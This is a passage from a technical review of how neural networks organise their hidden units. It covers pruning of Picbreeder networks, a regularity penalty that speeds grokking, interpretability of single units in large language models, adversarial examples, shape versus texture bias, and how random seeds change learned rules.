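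They also looked for ways to make gradient descent produce better-organised networks. Their main method removes duplicate units. It compares the maps of the units in each layer, randomly deletes one unit from each pair whose maps are too similar, retrains the remaining network and repeats. In one case, this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining maps were clearly more symmetric.

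The next table includes three established pruning methods, which remove parts of a network by other criteria. All three score zero. The three rows for duplicate removal differ only in the optimiser. The original Picbreeder networks score highest.

| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three established pruning methods (each) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Duplicate removal, trained with Adam | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
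| Duplicate removal, trained with Muon, a newer optimiser | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Duplicate removal, Muon with a more exact update | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Original Picbreeder network | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The gap between the last row and the others supports what Kumar and colleagues saw by eye. But 37% of the changes to the bred skull failed the test, which fits the qualification to premise 2. Networks pruned by different methods to similar numbers of weights got different scores, which suggests that the choice of remaining connections matters more than their number.

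But the score rewards networks for being insensitive to changes in their weights, so it does not quite measure organisation. Do and colleagues describe a weight as passing if the picture still shows the same object, but their instructions to the AI model are stricter and cover any meaningful change, including a change in the shape of a part. By that standard, a weight that neatly opens the skull's mouth could fail, while one that does nothing would pass. Yet Kumar and colleagues admired the bred network for the useful changes its weights could make.

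The fixed change of 0.5 also makes the score depend on how the weights are scaled, since it increases a weight of 10 by only 5% but makes a weight of 0.1 six times as large. This might partly explain the zeros, which are surprising because one would expect at least a few weights in any network to have little effect on the picture.

Do and colleagues found that wiring and depth both affect internal organisation. When they kept the bred network's wiring, including its weights of exactly 0 or 1, and trained the other weights from random values, the hidden units became partly symmetric, but training never recovered the original solution. They also added or removed up to three layers, using the same pruning method. The score peaked at a different depth for each picture. For the skull, the best depth was 12 layers, and the organisation disappeared with 11 or 13.

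A network with 13 layers can compute everything that one with 12 can, by passing values through the extra layer unchanged, so the failure at 13 layers must come from training or pruning. On a simpler task, in which small ReLU networks combined three striped patterns, the effect of depth was less sharp, and the best results came at roughly two to four layers.

The paper's explanation resembles the volume hypothesis. It estimates what share of the weight settings that fit the data are well organised, and finds that this share shrinks rapidly as networks become wider or deeper than necessary. It then argues that, at the ideal size, nearly every fitting network must be well organised, so training is bound to find one. This contradicts its own figures for the striped patterns, where the ideal network has two layers of six units and the estimated upper limit on the share is 0.26%. The simulations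 better support another part of the explanation, that well-organised solutions are flatter, as measured by the trace of the Hessian.

Training on more data did not help in the one case that Do and colleagues tried. A single network that learned to draw the skull, the butterfly and the apple had no visible organisation even after pruning. However, these pictures have little in common apart from their symmetry. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on many different skulls as a better test. Encoding the skulls' shared features once might then be easier than learning each skull separately.

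### A penalty that favours regular hidden units

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to get better organisation by changing the loss. Two members of the group, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the skull study. Their method trains a second network alongside the main one to recognise regular patterns in its hidden units:

1. It records the map of each hidden unit and rescales it to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that the main network gains nothing by simply shrinking its values.
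2. The second network compresses each map to two numbers and tries to rebuild the map from them. This works better for regular patterns than for irregular ones.
3. The main network trains on the usual loss plus a penalty for maps that are hard to rebuild.
4. The second network trains only on the quarter of each map that it rebuilds best, so that it does not learn to accommodate the irregular parts.

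In symbols, the main network's loss is

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{rebuild}}$$

where $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises during the first 5,000 steps, giving the network time to begin fitting the data. When Sheppard and colleagues trained a network on the Picbreeder butterfly in this way, the picture was almost unchanged, but the hidden units followed the butterfly's symmetry much better than those of a network trained without the penalty.

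By itself, this is weak evidence of better organisation, because the penalty rewards regular maps. The penalty also does not directly discourage duplication. In the earlier example with brightness $|x|$, the maps of the left and right units are both very simple, so the penalty would do little to merge them.

More importantly, the penalty sped up learning when Sheppard and colleagues trained Transformers on division modulo 97, in which $x/y=z$ means that $zy$ and $x$ leave the same remainder when divided by 97. With weight decay alone, one network took about 79,000 steps to grok the task. Adding the fastest version of the penalty reduced the median number of steps by a factor of about 12, over eight random starts for each method. Without weight decay, the penalty made grokking more than 100 times as fast as it was with no regularisation.

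These figures count the main network's steps but not the computation used to run and train the second network. They also come from a task whose solution is known to be highly regular, so a preference for regular units was likely to help. Still, this is the first result here to connect the organisation of hidden units with success on unseen examples. It suggests that gradient descent can reach regular solutions much sooner when the loss favours them, which agrees with the 1987 proposal to "program" a preference into the network.

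### Are large models fractured?

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem as the trained skull. They cite an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020. When asked how many items someone with 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers has, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials, but when the items were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it wrongly answered 10 every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but when asked to do the same with the words of a sentence, it also changed the second word in all three trials.

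In their view, a model that handles the same task differently in different settings probably has separate mechanisms for each. But comparing outputs does not show whether two computations are organised in the same way, even when the outputs differ. GPT-3 might have had a single procedure for addition and misread the number of geese. The second test also gave the model conflicting goals, because changing "I" to "you" makes "am" ungrammatical. GPT-4 got the animals right, but that does not show whether its mechanisms had merged or each had become reliable.

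Evidence from inside a network is more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite a Transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, which tracked the state of the board but apparently did so through many narrow rules. One rule applied only when a counter had just been placed on A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied. They also cite the "bag of heuristics" account of arithmetic in language models, which another group disputes, as described earlier.

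In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that large networks are much tidier than most researchers had believed. Many had concluded that a single hidden unit often has several unrelated jobs. For example, one unit in an early image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes much of this to flaws in older architectures and weak tools. In the last layer, almost none of the early network's units were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in an improved network of the same size trained on the same data. In language models, an estimated 90% or so of units have one main job, if we treat their positive and negative values separately.

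Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measured how few units a language model needs at a time. Keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 units for each token (a word or part of a word) raised the tested model's loss by just 2.9%.

That result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Someone trying to follow a single prediction therefore has more units to examine in the largest model.

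Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme, looked at what units contribute to a model's output instead of what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a unit added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One unit in a Llama model helped to produce the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The unit seems to have two unrelated functions when judged by the inputs that activate it, but it contributes the same thing to the output in both cases.

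*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* used individual units to steer models' behaviour, about as successfully as methods that require training. This is the closest parallel in large models to the orderly sweeps of the bred skull, though the paper tested only units selected for steering.

| Work | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Whether a model succeeds at similar tasks in different settings |
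| Cammarata | Whether a person can identify one main job for each unit |
| Tigges and colleagues | How few units a model needs for each token, and whether short descriptions predict what they do |
| Shone and Dunlap | Whether a unit adds unrelated concepts to the output at the same time |

The measurements of single units are evidence against the claim that large models are badly entangled, at least at the level of units, but they are much weaker evidence about fracture. In the two-unit network for $|x|$, each unit has one clear role, so the network is not entangled by these standards. Yet it encodes the two sides separately, and changing one output weight breaks the symmetry. A large model could likewise have thousands of readable units and still contain separate procedures for adding pencils and adding geese.

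Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units, because the model recalled facts through several paths. This suggests some duplication, and storing a fact in several places makes a network more tolerant of single changes. Tolerance alone therefore can't show that a network encodes something only once.

A more direct test of fracture would compare one skill in two settings. Researchers would find the units that a model uses in addition problems about pencils, alter them, and check whether its answers to addition problems about geese change in the same way. The answers should change in the same way if the model has a single procedure for addition. One encouraging case is the feature for 6 plus 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was also active outside ordinary sums.

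## What changes to inputs and training runs reveal

Besides sweeping a trained network's weights, researchers test networks by slightly changing only the inputs, or by repeating the training run from a different random start. People use "stability" to describe the results of all three tests, although a network can pass one and fail another.

### Adversarial examples

Tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called such altered images adversarial examples. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that gives

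$$f(x+r)=l$$

where $f$ is the network's classification and every pixel must stay within its normal range. With changes that people can hardly see, they made an early photograph classifier label a series of ordinary pictures as ostriches.

Random changes do far less harm than deliberately chosen changes of the same size. One network for recognizing handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, misclassified every training image after chosen changes of about 0.058 per pixel. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, almost twice as large, caused no errors on the same images.

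Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the difference with a weighted sum. Suppose a unit has $n$ inputs and its weights have an average size of $m$. If we move every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by

$$\varepsilon m n$$

If we instead choose the directions at random, most of the changes cancel. When all the weights have size $m$, the typical shift is only $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. The table uses invented weights to show the effect of many inputs.

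| Image | Inputs | Change per input | Weight size | Shift with chosen directions | Typical shift with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, 28 × 28 pixels | 784 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.84 | 0.28 |
| Colour photograph, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 10.5 | 0.027 |

A change of 0.007 is about the smallest that an ordinary image file can record in Goodfellow and colleagues' setup. Yet 150,528 such changes together move the sum by 10.5, which could easily outweigh the evidence for the correct class.

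In a deep network, we can find the directions by carrying backpropagation one layer further, to the inputs. This gives the slope of the loss for each pixel, and moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ according to the sign of its slope raises the loss. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, this method made one digit-recognition network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

The calculation proves that a linear model can have adversarial examples, but it may not fully explain adversarial examples in deep networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the calculation is exact only if the original and altered images lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they typically lie on different pieces, and that the path to an adversarial image crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction.

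Adversarial examples can also carry over from one training run to another. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. They made adversarial examples for the first network and enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel. The second network got 43% of them wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. The two networks must have learned some of the same weaknesses from different training images.

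### Predictive patterns that people do not use

One explanation is that the weaknesses come from real patterns in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any number computed from an image. If the label $y$ is +1 or −1, a feature $f$ is useful when it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0$$

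It is robust if this remains true after an opponent makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\right]>0$$

Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, and each pixel equals $0.05y$ plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel predicts the label poorly, but the sign of the sum of all the pixels gives the right label 94% of the time. If an opponent moves every pixel by 0.1 against the label, the average signal changes from $0.05y$ to $-0.05y$, and accuracy falls to 6%. So the sum is a useful feature but not a robust one. A person would see only noise in either version of the image.

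Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features:

1. They took a training photograph, for example of a dog, and picked a target class, such as "cat".
2. They altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the photograph as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", although people still saw a dog.
4. They trained a new network on a whole set of such images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

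| Training set | Correct on small photographs in ten classes (%) | Correct on a set of larger photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, target chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, same target for every image of a class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row shows the most striking result. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learned what dogs look like to people would call the dogs in the test set cats. To label these dogs correctly, the network had to learn patterns from the slight alterations and recognize them in ordinary photographs.

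The result for random targets is a little weaker, because the alterations might also have strengthened some visible features of the target class. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found it could account for a little of the accuracy. Leakage cannot explain the last row, where visible features point to the wrong answer.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that useful patterns can cause adversarial examples, but other replies to their work suggest that these patterns are not the only cause. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not fool other networks, and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights.

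Researchers also disagree about how closely these patterns relate to features that people recognise, and how useful they are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them are closely tied to such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test of usefulness, whether a network can learn good general representations from these patterns alone, and concludes that they are less useful than they seem.

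The relabelling experiment is good evidence for statement 3 of the 1987 claim, on the function reading. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, and nothing in the loss favours ears and tails over patterns that people cannot see. Designers can add such a preference. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained their digit network on adversarial examples, which cut its error on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. Ilyas and colleagues instead rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust network used, and ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network.

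### Shape and texture

People can see both the shape of a cat and the texture of its fur, and either cue may be enough to label a photograph. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made images in which the cues conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, to test which one convolutional networks rely on. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

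Among answers that matched one of the two cues, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

A preference for either shape or texture was largely compatible with the training labels. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels could not use overall shape, yet its top five guesses included the correct ImageNet label for 70.0% of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 chose shape 81% of the time. The same architecture and learning rule could therefore produce either preference.

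Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in the test. The "texture" also contained colours and small pieces of shape. It covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image than the shape did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time. They shuffled large tiles of the image to disrupt its overall shape, shuffled smaller tiles to disrupt local shape as well, smoothed the image to reduce texture, or removed the colour. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

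| Observer | Overall shape disrupted (%) | Local shape disrupted (%) | Texture reduced (%) | Colour removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 with basic training depended most on local shape. Better training more than doubled its score when local shape was disrupted, and CLIP came close to people on every measure. Networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and those for medical images relied more on colour.

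These results do not directly contradict the 2018 percentages, because the two studies measured different things. Burgert and colleagues measured how much a network's accuracy falls when one kind of feature is suppressed, while Geirhos and colleagues measured which feature determines its answer when shape and texture conflict. A network that can recognise a cat by either its outline or its fur would lose little accuracy without the fur texture, but it could still label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. The newer method also has faults, because smoothing leaves some texture behind and shuffled tiles create false edges.

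Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the percentages don't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They made separate images of clear shapes and clear textures and measured how highly a network ranked the correct label for each. By this measure, ResNet-50 showed almost no preference, with a texture score of 0.49, where 0.5 is neutral. All six larger models they tested, from the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 families, preferred shape.

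But *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), which again used conflicting cues, found that standard image networks mostly followed texture. Adding language guidance moved them towards shape. Whether a current network counts as "texture-biased" therefore depends on the test as well as its training. None of these results suggests that the bias is a fixed property of gradient descent.

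### Equal test scores and different behaviour

If the training examples fit more than one solution, chance may decide which one the network learns. A training run's random seed is a number that determines its random choices, usually the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs with different seeds can get the same test score but behave differently on unusual inputs.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on unseen examples of the same kind as the training data. Testing on such examples rules out most of the functions that fit the training set, but it cannot distinguish between models that differ only on inputs the test set does not contain.

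Underspecification is different from a misleading training set. One network for detecting skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks would have helped any network predict the training labels, so repeating the training would not have fixed the problem. When a procedure is underspecified, repeated runs may differ in whether they learn the right rule.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed, and tested every copy on ordinary and distorted photographs.

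| Test photographs | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |

The runs differed about 24 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and a run's score on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on the distorted ones. Even on ordinary photographs, runs with equal scores often disagreed about individual images. On average, two runs gave different answers for 16% of the images.

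Some of the variation in test error between seeds is noise from a limited test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separated this noise from real differences between runs by training two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on a small task. For the smaller model, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Real differences therefore made up about 7% of the variance between runs for the smaller model and about 86% for the larger one.

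D'Amour and colleagues report that ten copies of a network for detecting eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. Sample size does not easily explain the difference ($p=0.007$). Their evidence about skin disease is weaker. Only one of the four skin types they examined showed more variation than sampling noise would readily explain ($p=0.03$), and the chance of getting at least one p-value this low by chance in four independent tests is about 11%.

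Seed variation also makes it harder to show that one method beats another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) added seed variation to an existing model of false claims in medical imaging and found that researchers need stronger evidence than under the earlier model.

### Language models that disagree about sentence structure

The clearest example of different seeds leading to different rules comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). They fine-tuned the same copy of BERT 100 times, training it further to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer.

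On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

Guessing would give about 50%, so a model that gets 0% is applying a shortcut. It answers "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first, which works for most training examples. This shortcut is symmetric, since reordering the words never changes its answer, yet people prefer a rule that depends on who visited whom. Symmetry therefore doesn't reliably predict human preference when the order of the parts carries the meaning.

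The models were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of test sentences. Most of the variation came from sentences that contained the same words in a different arrangement.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the models using sentence structure and those using the shortcut lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space. If so, both kinds of solution may be stable under training, and which one a run reaches may depend on chance.

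### Seed variation in newer models

Repeating a run 100 times takes a lot of compute for large models, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that even comparisons between a few seeds are rare. The recent evidence therefore comes from related tasks and mostly small models. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), for example, the standard deviation of accuracy over five fine-tuning seeds was as high as about 4.3 percentage points (a variance of 18.2).

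Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that training runs of the same model can split into two groups. They replaced the last layers of Qwen2.5, a family of language models, with random weights 80 times and retrained the models on news articles and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the training data, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version never learned to answer in the required form and scored near 0%, while the others scored 25% or more. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version succeeded with that mixture, but they too split into two groups when the share of questions was lower, so the larger model needed a smaller share of questions to succeed reliably.

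The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that language models learned grammatical rules based on sentence structure if their training text contained enough complex sentences, and rules based on word order if the text was simpler. With text of intermediate complexity and variety, which rules a model learned depended on the random seed.

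Seeds can also have effects that appear only in later training. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small Transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks never saw the cities' coordinates, so they had to infer a map. Their final losses were within 5% of one another.

Yang and Park then fine-tuned every network to calculate the angle between two lines joining cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all from the Americas or all from elsewhere. On test examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. In repeated tests on seven of the networks, the seed of the first training stage usually mattered much more than the seed of the fine-tuning.

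The cause was how the networks represented the cities. Training a poor network to copy a good one's outputs left it at 7%, but training it to copy the good one's hidden values, and continuing to do so during fine-tuning, raised it to about 28%. The same method also helped two small Pythia language models. This supports Kumar and colleagues' argument that a network's internal organisation affects what it can learn next.

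At a larger scale, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated one comparison with three seeds on 3-billion-parameter models. The main effect of an extra training stage kept its direction and approximate size. This suggests the average effect is reliable, but three runs can easily miss a rare outcome. For example, only 15 of Yang and Park's 278 networks scored 30% or more. Three runs from that population would have an 85% chance of including no such network, and it would take about 55 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

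### Stable in one sense and unstable in another

Changing the inputs tests only the function a network computes, so two implementations of the same function have exactly the same adversarial examples, even if their hidden units differ. Training again with a different seed tests which solution training selects, and the new solution can differ from the first in function, implementation or both.

Neither test can settle statement 4, because neither displaces the weights of a trained network and then resumes training. A linear unit trained on the invented 1,000-pixel task shows that training can recover from changes to the weights even when small changes to the inputs ruin accuracy. With squared error and 100,000 examples, the loss has a single lowest point, where the curvature is about 3.5 in one direction and about 1 in the others. At a learning rate of 0.1, training reaches the same weights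 from every start and undoes half of any displacement within about seven steps. Yet a change of 0.1 per pixel cuts the unit's accuracy from 94% to about 6%.

The two-weight network from the discussion of curvature has the opposite problem. It multiplies its input by 1, so a small change in the input causes an equally small change in the output, but training can leave its weights at different points along the valley.

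| Network | Small, deliberate change to the input | New random start | Displaced weights, then more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear unit for the 1,000-pixel task | Most answers become wrong | Same weights | Weights return |
| Two-weight network | Output changes very little | Same function, different weights | Weights return only partly |
| Digit network of Goodfellow and colleagues, after adversarial training | 17.9% of altered images wrong | Test error of 0.77% in four runs and 0.83% in one | Not tested |
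| BERT models of McCoy and colleagues | Not tested | Same test score, different rules for sentence structure | Not tested |

McCoy and colleagues published the weights of all 100 models, so the last test in the table would be fairly easy to run on BERT. One could add noise to the weights of a model that uses sentence structure, fine-tune it again on the original examples, and check whether it still correctly identifies who visited whom. Repeating this with models that use the shortcut would show whether the rule people prefer is less likely to survive noise and retraining than the one they would reject.
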